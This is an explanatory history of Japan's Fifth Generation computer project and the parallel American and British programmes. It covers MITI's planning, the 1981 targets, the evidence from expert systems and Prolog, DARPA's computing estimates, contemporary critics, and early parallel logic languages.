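# Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the 1980s race to build intelligent machines

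## What the Fifth Generation project was and where it came from

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project was a Japanese government research programme that ran from April 1982 to March 1993. It aimed to build computers that draw conclusions from stored knowledge, at a time when most computers did arithmetic and kept records. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) planned and funded the project. Its central laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo, drew its staff largely from engineers on loan from electronics companies. The planners called what the machines would do "knowledge information processing", which roughly meant applied artificial intelligence (AI). By the end of 1983 the United States and Britain had large computing programmes of their own, each partly in response to Japan.

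### Four generations and a fifth

Engineers of the 1970s sorted computers into generations by the component that did the switching. Machines of the 1950s used valves (vacuum tubes), and those of the 1960s used transistors. In the 1970s makers put many transistors on a single chip, the integrated circuit, and in the 1980s they moved to very large-scale integration (VLSI), with tens of thousands of transistors or more on each chip. Cusumano (1989) sets out the scheme with those dates in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*, but it was never exact. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, quotes a complaint from 1983 that, by components alone, the most powerful computers of 1980 belonged to the second and third generations and a hobbyist's machine to the fifth.

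All four generations kept the same internal organisation, named after the mathematician John von Neumann. Instructions and data are stored together in memory. The processor fetches an instruction, fetches the data it needs, carries the instruction out and moves on to the next. Better components make each step faster, but the steps still happen one at a time. In 1985 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development*, judged that this design was close to its speed limit and that large further gains would need many processors working at once. This view was common at the time, but single processors kept getting much faster for about another twenty years.

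The Japanese planners expected the fifth generation to use VLSI chips, like the fourth, but to differ in how the machine was organised and what it did at each step. About a thousand processors would share the work, and the basic operation would be an inference, which takes a rule and some facts and yields a new fact. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes logical inference using knowledge bases as the "kernel function" of future systems. To combine parallel processing with inference, the planners chose logic programming, in which a program is a set of logical statements and the computer runs it by proving a conclusion from them.

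### How MITI organised research

MITI had been running joint research among competing companies since the 1960s. The ministry had much less control over Japanese industry than foreigners often imagined, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Foreign Information Technology Research and Development*, which pointed out that MITI had tried and failed in the 1970s to merge the country's car makers into three groups. Much of its influence came from informal advice with no legal force. Officials, professors and company managers met in standing councils to debate where technology was going, and if they reached agreement, MITI turned the result into a national project. It then formed the rival firms into a research association and contributed a fairly small sum, often on condition that the firms matched it. The research was meant to stop short of any particular product, so that each firm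 could use the results to compete with the others. Between 1966 and 1979 the government spent about $400 million on 16 such projects.

The first computer project of this kind was a response to IBM. IBM had announced its System/360 range in 1964, and MITI feared that IBM would take over the Japanese market, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Establishment of the Ultra-High-Performance Electronic Computer Research Association*. In 1966 the ministry brought NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu into one association and invested ¥10 billion over five years. It hoped the three companies would settle on a common design, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Launch of the large ultra-high-performance computer development project*.

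The VLSI project, which made the method famous, came ten years later. From 1976 to 1979, five companies (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba) worked together on making chips with much finer features. METI, the ministry that succeeded MITI, puts the cost at about ¥73 billion, of which the government paid ¥29 billion. About 100 researchers moved into a shared laboratory in premises leased from NEC. Its director, Yasuo Tarui, came from the government's Electrotechnical Laboratory. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, he later credited the success partly to the choice of topics. The group worked on problems that all five firms shared, such as crystals and fine patterning, and left out chip design, where they were rivals.

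Japan's share of the world semiconductor market rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988. METI credits the project with a good part of this rise, but it is judging its own predecessor's work, and the companies were spending heavily on chips anyway. The project impressed American officials and firms, who complained about it. "Targeting", the practice of singling out an industry for state help, became a contentious issue in trade disputes between the two countries.

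MITI's record in software was much worse, and the Fifth Generation project would need new software as much as new hardware. Cusumano describes most of the joint software projects as embarrassing failures. In 1966 MITI organised the Japan Software Company, with a subsidy of ¥2 billion and 200 engineers, to produce a common language for the incompatible machines of Hitachi, Fujitsu and NEC. The company failed completely, and MITI dissolved it in 1972. A later project to automate programming, with 17 firms and ¥7.5 billion, made no visible progress in its first two years. It ended with about 20 tools, mostly for a programming language that few people used and a style of working that was going out of date. One exception was a ten-year pattern recognition project, begun in 1971, which helped Toshiba and Fujitsu make machines that read addresses for the post office.

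National pride was also a motive. Japan had built its computer industry largely on American and British ideas, and critics at home and abroad accused it of copying. John McCarthy, a leading American AI researcher who had visited ICOT, wrote in a 1983 review of the book *The Fifth Generation* that many people, Japanese included, thought the country's success relied too much on imported science for its own self-respect or the respect of others. He saw the project as an attempt to end that reliance. Koichi Furukawa, who worked on the project, gave a similar account in an overview that Kahaner (1993) passed on to American readers in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. Furukawa recalled that officials wanted Japan to stop catching up and start contributing to world science, with the risks that this involved. MITI therefore invited foreign researchers to take part and published interim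 results at international meetings.

The central ideas were nonetheless European and American. Logic programming came from Alain Colmerauer in Marseilles and Robert Kowalski in London, and some of the thinking about parallel machines came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). McCarthy reported that some Japanese university scientists still thought the project was too oriented toward the West.

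### Expert systems and the state of AI around 1980

The AI technique that attracted most attention when the project began was the expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's judgement by applying hand-written if-then rules. To make one, a programmer interviews the specialist and writes down the rules of thumb that emerge. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, decides which rules apply to the case in hand. A very small expert system for a car that will not start might have three rules:

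1. If the engine does not turn and the headlights are dim, then the battery is flat.
2. If the battery is flat and it is less than two years old, then suspect the charging system.
3. If the charging system is suspect and the alternator belt is loose, then tighten the belt.

Suppose the owner reports a silent engine, dim headlights, a one-year-old battery and a loose belt. The first rule applies and adds a new fact, that the battery is flat. That fact lets the second rule apply, and the second rule's conclusion lets the third apply, so the program advises the owner to tighten the belt. Each application of a rule is one inference. The program can list the rules it used so that a mechanic can check the reasoning, and its author can add a fourth rule without rewriting the others. But if the car has run out of petrol and the engine turns normally, none of the rules applies, and the program can't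 give any advice because it has no general knowledge of cars.

Real systems had hundreds of rules or more. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford University, one of the leading groups, wrote programs that dealt with problems in chemistry and medicine.

By then, AI had already been through one cycle of hope and disappointment. The field took its name from a conference that McCarthy organised at Dartmouth College in 1956, and some of the pioneers of computing had expected machines to match human intellect soon. Instead, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, methods that worked on small problems repeatedly became impossibly slow when researchers gave them more information or more realistic situations. Gaines wrote that AI was "oversold in the 1960s" and met a backlash in the 1970s. As part of that backlash, British and American funders cut their support for AI research, in Britain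 after a damning 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill.

Optimism about AI was growing around 1980, as the first commercial products of some 25 years of research reached customers. These included expert systems, programs that let people question a database in ordinary English, and vision systems for factory robots. McCarthy, who had watched press interest in AI come and go in what he took to be a seven-year cycle, thought this round was better founded than earlier ones because companies were now willing to pay for the results. But most of the serious American research was still done at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie-Mellon University, and the Office of Technology Assessment considered the available technology useful for only a limited range of tasks. MITI was therefore planning a ten-year national project around a field that had only just begun to earn money.

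### From the study committee to the closing conference

In the mid-1970s MITI asked the Japan Information Processing Development Center, a computing body that often worked with the ministry, to look into a computer that would depart from existing theory. A formal study followed in 1979. Its committee and subcommittees had about a hundred members and, according to Furukawa, held well over a hundred meetings. They considered several directions, including better workstations and supercomputers for science, before settling on inference and knowledge bases. The objectives were in place by the end of 1980 and the technical framework a year later.

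The two most important figures in the project were Tohru Moto-oka, a University of Tokyo professor who chaired the main committee, and Kazuhiro Fuchi of the Electrotechnical Laboratory, who chaired the subcommittee on theory and became the director of ICOT. McCarthy called the project Fuchi's brainchild. In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (1987), Fuchi described the objective as "a new framework of computer technology" with an inference machine at its core. He expected that machine to replace the general-purpose computers of the day.

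MITI presented the plan to Japanese and foreign specialists at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. It announced national projects in supercomputing and robotics at the same time, which caused lasting confusion. The supercomputer project, which started in January 1982, aimed to build a very fast machine for scientific arithmetic that would compete with the American Cray computers. Gaines complained that much of the press treated it and the Fifth Generation as the same project. Even the Office of Technology Assessment wrongly described new supercomputers from Fujitsu and Hitachi as a major step towards fifth-generation computers.

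ICOT opened in April 1982 with about 40 researchers, all under 35 and on three-year loans from their companies. MITI had expected the companies to share the cost, as they had in the chip project, but they declined. Eight firms sent staff at the government's expense, and the budget came to about half what the ministry had first proposed. Cusumano found little enthusiasm among the firms, except at Mitsubishi Electric, which had agreed to build the hardware. He thought the work was too risky and too far from any product. Firms also could not easily use the money for their own research, because most of the work took place in a shared laboratory with shared targets.

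The plan had three stages. The researchers would study existing methods and build basic tools from 1982 to 1984, make small and medium-sized parts of the system from 1985 to 1988, and build a complete prototype from 1989 to 1991. According to ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, Fuchi's team drew up the detailed plan for each stage at the end of the one before, and the budget depended on what they had achieved.

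ICOT presented its results at a large conference in Tokyo from 1 to 5 June 1992. According to Michard's review of the event, it had about 200 researchers by then, including foreign visitors. MITI had extended the last stage by a year for evaluation and improvements, so the project formally closed in March 1993, after eleven years. This is why some accounts end it in 1992 and others in 1993. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total investment as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

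A two-year follow-on project then tried to spread the results. Most of ICOT's larger programs ran properly only on ICOT's own machines, which almost nobody outside had, so the follow-on team set out to adapt them to ordinary computers running Unix. MITI's next large venture, the Real World Computing programme, kept the interest in parallel machines but aimed at what its organisers called human-like "soft" information processing (Rehn and Barron, *ONRASIA Scientific Information Bulletin*, 1993).

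### The three national programmes

The American counterpart was Strategic Computing, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range military research. The British counterpart was the Alvey programme, named after John Alvey, who chaired the committee that proposed it. Some writers date Alvey from 1983 to 1988 because the government launched it in 1983 for a five-year term. Others use 1984 to 1990 because the first research projects started in 1984 and the last finished around 1990.

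| | Fifth Generation project | Strategic Computing | Alvey programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan | United States | Britain |
| Dates | 1982 to March 1993 | 1983 to 1993 | 1983 to 1988 (planned term); 1984 to 1990 (research projects) |
| Sponsor | MITI | DARPA | Department of Trade and Industry, Ministry of Defence, Science and Engineering Research Council, with industry |
| Budget | About ¥54 billion | About $1 billion | £350 million, including industry's share |
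| Stated aim | Parallel computers for knowledge information processing | Machine intelligence for military use, such as unmanned vehicles, an assistant for pilots and battle management | Joint research by firms and universities in software engineering, VLSI chips, knowledge-based systems and the interface between people and computers |

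## What the planners promised and the evidence they cited

The Japanese planners published their goals before they had a laboratory or a budget. The Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), which ran the study for MITI, published the study committee's findings in autumn 1981 as *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981). An official summary, JIPDEC (1982), followed in March 1982, a month before ICOT opened. It also contains the minutes of the closing panel at the October 1981 Tokyo conference, where foreign and Japanese specialists gave the planners their opinions.

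### The targets of 1981

The planners' most exact target was for speed, measured in logical inferences per second (LIPS). They estimated that the computers then in use ran at 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS and aimed for 100 million to 1 billion by the end of the project. A conventional computer needed at least a hundred instructions for one inference, so even the lower target meant about 10 billion instructions a second. Gaines reported that ICOT's first machine, which made one inference at a time, ran at 30,000 LIPS in December 1983, and gave 1 billion LIPS as the eventual speed of the parallel machine. Reaching the target range would therefore require a machine 3,300 to 33,000 times as fast as ICOT's first.

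The targets for what the machines would do were looser, though some had numbers. The translation system was to have a vocabulary of 100,000 words and get 90% of the work right, with people correcting the rest. A typewriter that took dictation would recognise about 10,000 words. Knowledge bases, the organised stores the machines would use for reasoning, would hold tens of thousands of rules. The official summary lists a system for understanding pictures but sets no standard for it. JIPDEC also wanted computers to write their own programs from a description in ordinary language, because software had come to cost more than hardware. The planners also had social aims, such as saving energy, coping with an ageing population and raising productivity in farming and public services.

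The engineering at the core of the plan was much narrower. JIPDEC described three new machines by analogy with the parts of an ordinary computer. An inference machine would replace the central processor, a knowledge base machine would replace the memory and file system, and an "intelligent interface" machine would handle input and output. Engineers could design an inference machine to a specification and then time it. The LIPS target belongs to this part of the plan, and a machine could meet it whether or not its conclusions were useful.

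McCarthy made the same distinction in his 1983 review. He called parallel machines for logic programming "a straightforward engineering task" and had little doubt that this part would succeed, but he thought common-sense knowledge and reasoning needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule.

### Whether the plan forecast human-level AI

According to the plan's official summary, the machines' intelligence would improve "to approach that of a human being". Moto-oka's 1982 version, which Gaines quotes, uses "match" instead of "approach". Neither version includes a test for deciding when a machine had reached that level. JIPDEC also asked for computers that could learn, associate and infer as people do, make sense of vague requests and reach new judgements of their own. JIPDEC was also imprecise about timing. It thought it "quite natural to hope" that systems representing a quantum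 leap would appear in about ten years, but elsewhere in the same summary it expected fifth-generation computers to be in wide use in the 1990s.

Wolfgang Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, wrote in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) that the original report contained a vision of knowledge engineering "for political reasons", and that the public mistook this vision for the project's final targets. He knew the planners well, having discussed the idea with Fuchi since 1979 and lectured at the 1981 conference. He also shared Fuchi's faith in logic, and he acknowledged that readers might consider him biased.

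Later statements from people close to the project fit Bibel's account. Fuchi told a translation conference in 1987 that the project "does not directly include machine translation", which he described as a likely future application. Shapiro (1992) looked back at a report he had written ten years earlier as a young Israeli researcher interested in the project. He had described the ultimate goal as integrated hardware and software for the major computer applications of the next decade, and did not mention matching people.

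But the public had some excuse for seeing the plan as more than a distant vision. The official summary listed machine translation first among the basic applications, and the target was 90% accuracy. By 1987 Fuchi was describing a smaller project than the one JIPDEC had announced.

The planners expected that within about ten years one family of machines would hold conversations, translate, interpret pictures and reason from expert knowledge. They did not forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or name a year for it. They did compare the expected result to human intelligence, but only vaguely. McCarthy wrote at the time that "knowledge information processing" was a vague term for promising important advances towards AI without committing to a level of performance.

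### What expert systems had shown

JIPDEC wrote that the technology needed for more intelligent computers "has matured", and cited research in AI and pattern recognition as part of the reason. The best evidence was expert systems, two of which had measured results by 1981.

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues wrote at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It had about 500 rules and worked backwards from a possible diagnosis, prompting the doctor for the symptoms and laboratory results its rules required. In a test that its developers published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten cases of meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's choices as acceptable, against 42.5% to 62.5% for five specialists on the medical faculty. The result was strong, but it covered only ten cases of one disease, and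 MYCIN never went into routine use in hospitals.

R1, later renamed XCON, did go into routine use, at Digital Equipment Corporation in 1980. John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University wrote it for the company, whose VAX computers came in so many combinations of parts that technicians had to check every order for missing or incompatible components. The program read the order, added what was missing and worked out where everything should go in the cabinets. Before that, in late 1979, Digital's experts checked its work on 50 orders and found a dozen errors in its knowledge, which the developers corrected. At the Tokyo panel, a delegate from Digital mentioned that the company was using expert systems and urged the planners to build a fair number of them soon, so that they could see which features mattered.

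MYCIN and R1 showed that programs with several hundred hand-written rules could match specialists at a clearly limited task, provided the specialists could put what they knew into words. R1's task, configuring computers, required a catalogue of parts and very little other knowledge. The planners concluded that machines with far more rules and far faster inference would be useful in almost any field, and JIPDEC wrote of "consultant systems for all mankind".

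However, faster inference would not help anyone write the rules. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan for the American programme, said that the most time-consuming step in building an expert system was getting the expert to spell out the knowledge and encoding it for the computer. *Fifth Generation Computing* (1984), a Canadian government report, described building an expert system as "far from a matter of routine engineering practice", but said the potential payoffs justified a substantial national effort. The Tokyo panel had raised the same problem two years earlier. C. Read, who directed a research organisation owned by the major British banks, warned that work on organising the information had to start at once, or the engineers might end up with the tools and no knowledge to put in them.

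### What Prolog had shown

The choice of logic programming rested on about ten years of experience with Prolog. J. A. Robinson of Syracuse University told its history in a public lecture at ICOT, *Logic Programming* (1983). He had devised resolution, the method of automatic proof on which Prolog depends. In the late 1950s, researchers had begun to program computers to prove theorems, but the number of possibilities quickly became unmanageable. Resolution was an improvement. In the late 1960s Cordell Green at Stanford used it to build a system that answered questions, but this too worked only on fairly small problems. Larger ones led to what Robinson called "combinatorial explosions".

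Such an explosion happens even when a program can choose among only three rules at every step. A proof of ten steps is then one of 3¹⁰ possible paths, or about 59,000, and a proof of twenty steps is one of nearly 3.5 billion. A computer 10,000 times as fast can search only about eight steps deeper in the same time, because eight more steps multiply the number of paths by 3⁸, or 6,561. So for problems of this kind, a faster computer helps little unless something also narrows the search.

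Prolog narrows the search by restricting the form of the statements a programmer may write. Colmerauer's group created it in 1971. Kowalski then showed how to read each step of a proof as an ordinary step of computation. David Warren in Edinburgh wrote a version for the DEC-10 computer that was fast enough for practical work, and Robinson credited it with making logic programming "a useful tool for all manner of purposes".

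This was good evidence that a language based on logic could be practical on a conventional computer. But according to Kowalski (1982), the planners also saw uses for logic programming in AI, databases and software specification, and meant to exploit its potential on machines with many processors, where nobody had yet run large logic programs. Robinson was delighted by the Japanese project but had reservations about Prolog. Programmers had to think about the order of the machine's search, and used a special command, the "cut", to stop it from exploring useless paths. He hoped that parallel versions would make such tricks unnecessary.

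### Cheaper chips and designs for parallel machines

The planners' best-measured evidence was the trend in chips. According to Gaines, the number of gates (elementary switching circuits) on a chip doubled every year from 1959 until the early 1970s and every eighteen months from 1973 to 1984. Even the slower rate multiplies the number by about a hundred in ten years. Gaines calculated that in 1984 the industry made about 25 chips for every person in the world. He expected a surplus that only ordinary consumers could absorb, and he thought they would want computers they could talk to without training. In his view, this explained why the Japanese cared so much about speech, pictures and everyday language. If he was right, the chip trend gave Japanese companies a strong reason to want such machines, but it did not show how to make computers understand speech.

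Denser chips did not make each processor a hundred times as fast. DARPA put the gain in circuit speed at 20% to 30% a year at most, which compounds to a factor of between 6 and 14 over ten years. ICOT needed a factor of 3,300 to get from 30,000 to 100 million LIPS. Parallel processing would have to supply the remaining factor of about 240 to 540, and ten times as much to reach a billion LIPS. These figures hold only if the processors share the work perfectly and never wait for one another.

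Parallel machines on this scale existed only as designs. DARPA reported that several research groups had "workable concepts" for them, but that the few commercial attempts had produced systems with only a few processors, and that practical experience with experimental ones was "still very limited". JIPDEC's summary lists the dataflow machine, in which each operation starts as soon as its data arrive, among the new designs to build on. McCarthy was confident that the machines could be built, and his view carries some weight because he was sceptical about much of the rest of the plan. Using them would also require parallel algorithms, which divide a problem among the processors, and DARPA's plan for vision listed these as still to be developed.

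### MITI's industrial record

Foreigners took the plan seriously partly because it came from Japan. Gaines wrote that the country's record in cars and semiconductors made its plans for high technology credible. The chip project of the late 1970s was the obvious precedent.

S. Okamatsu, MITI's representative on the Tokyo panel, said that the ministry's information technology policy had so far been to catch up by developing technologies after other countries had announced them. He called the Fifth Generation project "a complete departure from the past" (JIPDEC printed the remarks in full). MITI had succeeded when it knew that a technology was possible and roughly what it looked like, so those successes were weaker evidence about a project that had to invent its own goal. MITI's software projects were in some ways a closer comparison, and most of them had failed.

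Forecasts about computing had generally been poor. Gaines reviewed a 1974 article by Withington that tried to predict the fifth generation. Withington expected magnetic bubble memories, which lost out to semiconductors, and interactive languages, which arrived a generation early. Gaines also found that overall trends had usually arrived sooner than forecasters predicted, so past errors gave no simple reason to expect the Japanese to be late.

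### DARPA's arithmetic

The American planners gave more of the calculations behind their plan, which DARPA published on 28 October 1983. Its proposed demonstrations included a vehicle that would drive itself up to 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h. The vehicle would need an expert system to plan the route and steer, and a vision system to find roads, obstacles and landmarks. DARPA estimated how much computing each system would require and compared that with what was then available. The ratios and doublings in the table follow from DARPA's figures.

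| | State of the art in 1983 | Estimated need | Ratio | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the expert system | 2,000 on average | 6,500 | 3.25 | 1.7 |
| Rules fired per second | 50 to 100 | 7,000 | 70 to 140 | 6.1 to 7.1 |
| Instructions per second for vision | 30 to 40 million | 10 to 100 billion | 250 to 3,300 | 8.0 to 11.7 |
| Operations per second for vision (long-range goal) | Under 100 million | 1 trillion | More than 10,000 | More than 13.3 |

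The last row comes from a later part of the plan, where DARPA gives the required improvement as a factor of 10⁶. Its own figures imply a factor closer to 10⁴. This discrepancy of about a hundredfold shows how rough the estimates were.

Circuits that get 20% to 30% faster each year double in speed every 2.6 to 3.8 years. With faster circuits alone, the smallest increase in computing speed needed for vision would have taken 21 to 30 years, and the long-range goal at least 35 to 50. DARPA wanted its vision system to manage reconnaissance in changing surroundings by fiscal year 1992, and expected massively parallel machines to provide the rest of the speed. The computers also had to fit into 6 to 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt, which meant cutting weight, space and power by a factor of between 10 and 10,000.

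DARPA estimated these needs by "scaling up from laboratory experiments". In one experiment it described, a university's robot cart found its way along corridors with obstacles in them, but needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved. DARPA reckoned that a walking pace would take about a thousand times as much computing power. At 60 km/h a vehicle covers a metre in 0.06 seconds, so the cart's program would have to run 15,000 times as fast, even in a scene no more complicated than a corridor.

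All this assumes, without saying so, that a method that works in the laboratory will still work at a larger scale. If so, progress depends mainly on hardware, and the table gives a fair idea of how much is needed. Otherwise, a computer 15,000 times as fast might let the cart move quickly down corridors but still leave it unable to tell a shadow from a ditch. DARPA's planners knew that existing programs recognised objects only in "highly specific task domains". They wrote that researchers would have to find more general techniques that could cope with shadows, partly hidden objects and unfamiliar angles, so the estimate of 10 to 100 billion instructions a second was for programs that nobody had yet written.

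The figures for the expert system have the same weakness. Firing one rule could take tens of thousands of instructions, and DARPA expected the number to rise as situations became more complex. Even at 10,000 instructions a rule, 7,000 rules a second comes to 70 million instructions a second, about twice what the most powerful conventional computers could manage. DARPA cautioned that its figures for rules per second were only for comparison. The increase from 2,000 rules to 6,500 is smaller than the others, but it raises the number of pairs of rules that might interfere with each other from 2 million to 21 million. The estimate that 6,500 rules would be enough to drive across open country was only a guess, because nobody had written the rules down.

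Elsewhere in the plan, DARPA did treat scaling up as a risk. It chose its military applications partly to test the technology at a realistic scale and so guard against unexpected changes in performance. This precaution was sensible and made the demonstrations a real test of the premise. But DARPA had already said it believed the goals were achievable.

The Japanese planners at JIPDEC similarly wrote that intelligent systems depended on "great improvements" in processing speed and memory. That was probably true, but neither group had good evidence that speed and memory were the main things missing.

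### What the doubters said and how the planners replied

The Japanese planners heard many doubts at the Tokyo panel. I. Toda, of the telephone company NTT, raised the most practical objection. He said it was extremely difficult to design a general-purpose machine from the outset in a field where people had little experience. He advised the project to build systems for particular applications first and let the general design emerge from them. He also expected that turning the research into products would take more than ten times the effort of the research itself.

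The foreign panellists were polite but had questions. Norbert Szyperski, who headed West Germany's national computing research centre, was "not fully convinced" by all the design assumptions and called the project's name a very good marketing idea. P. J. Riganati of the US National Bureau of Standards wanted the planners to publish a list of what the project was not, and expected significant failures as well as successes. The French mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions thought the planners had not consulted enough users.

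An audience member, thinking of a recent mining disaster in Hokkaido, suggested robots that could dig coal while the miners sat at television screens. Hajime Karatsu, who had led the planners' work on social needs, answered that he believed this was "incorporated somewhere in the project".

Moto-oka, who chaired the panel, took the neglect of applications to be the main criticism. He replied that the project lacked the resources to broaden too far, and that finding a compromise would be a major question from then on. He compared the project to the space shuttle, as a way to run experiments and to show that venturing into the unknown could be worthwhile. Okamatsu argued that governments should support work with wide effects that was too slow, risky and expensive for private firms. Both men gave reasonable arguments for funding research, but neither addressed Toda's point about the order in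 which to do things, and ICOT went on to build the general machine first.

Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher and longtime critic of AI, attacked the evidence from expert systems. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules, while experts recognise situations from long experience and often can't say how. If so, the rules a programmer gets from an expert will produce competent performance at best. MYCIN's score against the faculty specialists counts against the broadest form of this argument. But the argument is more persuasive for driving, seeing and understanding speech, which people do well without being able to explain how, and which were among the abilities the planners wanted.

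J. Marshall Unger, an American specialist in the Japanese language, published *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* in 1987, when the project was half over. He argued that Japan was betting on AI because its writing system, with thousands of characters, made ordinary office computing slow and awkward, and machines that understood speech and text would spare the country from reforming its script. Unger did not think that AI would solve the problem. The prominence of speech and documents in the 1981 plan fits his account and Gaines's argument about consumers equally well.

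The AI researcher McCarthy studied common sense, the everyday knowledge that lets people see, for instance, that a tipped glass will spill. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on it, the answer was "no-one". He doubted that engineers on three-year loans from computer companies were suited to the problem, and he was not optimistic that the project would solve it in time.

McCarthy also warned Americans against answering Japan with anything like the Apollo programme. Apollo's managers could see from the start how to reach the Moon, so they could push the work in the plan and cut everything else. He thought this approach would be disastrous in AI, where nobody could predict which research would matter. ICOT's planners partly allowed for this uncertainty by settling the details of each stage only as the previous one was ending, but they did not leave the choice of logic programming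 open in the same way.

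## How logic programs were meant to run on parallel machines

The logical meaning of a logic program does not depend on the order in which a computer uses its statements, so ICOT's researchers hoped to have many processors work on different parts of the same program at once. But Colmerauer's group had designed Prolog for a single processor. By 1985 ICOT had chosen a different language for its parallel machines, which, unlike Prolog, did not search for answers automatically.

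### Horn clauses, Prolog and logical inferences

The statements in a Prolog program are Horn clauses, which take their name from the logician Alfred Horn. Each has one conclusion and any number of conditions, including none. The conclusion comes first, the sign `:-` means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and". Names that begin with a capital letter are variables. Four clauses are enough for a small program about a family:

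```
parent(hana, emi).
parent(hana, ken).
parent(ken, yui).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first three are facts: Hana is a parent of Emi and of Ken, and Ken is a parent of Yui. The last is a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z.

To find out whether Hana is Yui's grandparent, a user types `grandparent(hana, yui)`. Prolog treats this as a goal to prove:

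1. It looks for a clause whose conclusion matches the goal. The rule does, if X is `hana` and Z is `yui`. Prolog replaces the goal with the rule's two conditions, which become the sub-goals `parent(hana, Y)` and `parent(Y, yui)`.
2. It takes the left sub-goal first and tries the clauses from the top. The first fact matches, with Y as `emi`, which leaves `parent(emi, yui)`.
3. Nothing matches `parent(emi, yui)`. Prolog returns to its last choice, cancels the value of Y and tries the second fact, which makes Y `ken`.
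4. The remaining sub-goal is now `parent(ken, yui)`. It matches the third fact, and since no sub-goals are left, the proof is complete.

The matching is called unification, which means finding values for the variables that make two expressions identical. Returning to an earlier choice is called backtracking. The same four lines can answer other queries. If the user types `grandparent(hana, Who)`, Prolog finds that `Who` is Yui.

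*The Family of Concurrent Logic Programming Languages* (Shapiro, 1989) describes such a computation as repeating one step, called Reduce. The computer takes a goal, finds a clause whose conclusion matches it and replaces the goal with the clause's conditions. One logical inference is roughly one such step, so a machine's speed in LIPS is the number of goals it can replace in a second. The proof above took four inferences, including the wasted match with Emi.

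LIPS counts useful and wasted steps alike. It also ignores the size of each step, although matching two long structures takes more work than matching two names. Programmers often timed Prolog systems on a short program that reverses a list of 30 items in a deliberately inefficient way, which takes 496 inferences. A machine running at 30,000 LIPS finishes it in about a sixtieth of a second. The program was a fair test of basic speed, but it gave little idea of how a machine would perform on problems that required a lot of searching.

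### Fuchi's bridge

Fuchi conjectured that logic programming could be the "bridge" between knowledge information processing and parallel computer architecture. The connection with knowledge was easy to see, because the if-then rules of an expert system are essentially Horn clauses in a different notation. The connection with hardware was more speculative. Different processors might prove the conditions of a rule at the same time, or try different rules that might apply. One language could then serve both the people who wrote down knowledge and the engineers who designed machines.

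Kazunori Ueda, the ICOT researcher who designed the language that the project finally adopted, recalled in his lecture *言語をつくる* ("Making Languages") (上田, 2018) that the gap between knowledge processing and parallel hardware was big and the range of possible designs was vast. ICOT decided to start in the middle by defining a "kernel language" based on logic, then build machines below it and applications above it. It planned three of these languages: KL0, a sequential one to get the work started; KL1, a parallel one for system software and applications; and KL2, for representing knowledge.

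Ueda calls the choice of logic programming a working hypothesis. Building on it was risky because a weakness in the kernel language would affect both the hardware and the applications.

### Two ways to divide the work

*Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of parallelism in logic programs. And-parallelism means working on several sub-goals of the same proof at once. Or-parallelism means exploring alternative proofs at once, for example by trying every clause that matches a goal.

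And-parallelism is simple when the sub-goals share no variables, but they often do. In the family program, one processor could work on `parent(hana, Y)` while another works on `parent(Y, yui)`. The first might set Y to Emi and the second might set it to Ken. At least one of them would then have to undo its choice, along with any work other processors had done based on that value.

Shapiro gives the example of a program that adds up the list 1, 2 by keeping a running total and looking up each sum in a table. In the right order, it adds 1 to 0 and then 2 to 1. If it tries the second addition before it has the result of the first, it may pick the entry 2 + 2 = 4, which fixes the running total at 2. The first addition then fails because 1 + 0 is not 2. Prolog avoids this mistake by always working from left to right. A parallel language has to give up that strict order, so it needs another way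 to make a sub-goal wait for its data.

Or-parallelism avoids this kind of waiting, because one processor can follow Emi while another follows Ken. But Y now has two values. Ueda (1990) points out in *Designing a Concurrent Programming Language* that or-parallel Prolog has to maintain several sets of variable values, while a simpler language could use just one. The alternatives can also soon outnumber the processors because of the combinatorial explosion that Robinson described, and most of them may fail to produce a solution.

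These problems were hard, but researchers made some progress on them. Körner and colleagues describe two or-parallel systems, Aurora and MUSE, that came out of an informal collaboration between Swedish, British and American researchers and supported the whole of Prolog. A group at the University of Texas developed &-Prolog, an and-parallel system whose compiler analysed programs to find sub-goals that could run at the same time. It ran programs usefully faster on machines whose processors shared one memory. But most of this work came after 1985, when ICOT had already chosen another approach.

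### From Concurrent Prolog to Guarded Horn Clauses

In April 1983 ICOT set up a group under Koichi Furukawa to design KL1. According to Ueda's lecture, the group wanted a general-purpose language in which people could write parallel algorithms, an operating system and programs that manipulate other programs. That October ICOT invited three foreign designers of parallel logic languages for intensive discussions. Keith Clark and Steve Gregory created PARLOG, in which the programmer declares which parts of a goal are inputs and which are outputs. Ehud Shapiro created Concurrent Prolog, in which the programmer marks individual variables as read-only. A goal that needs the value of a read-only variable waits until another goal supplies it, which solves the running-total problem.

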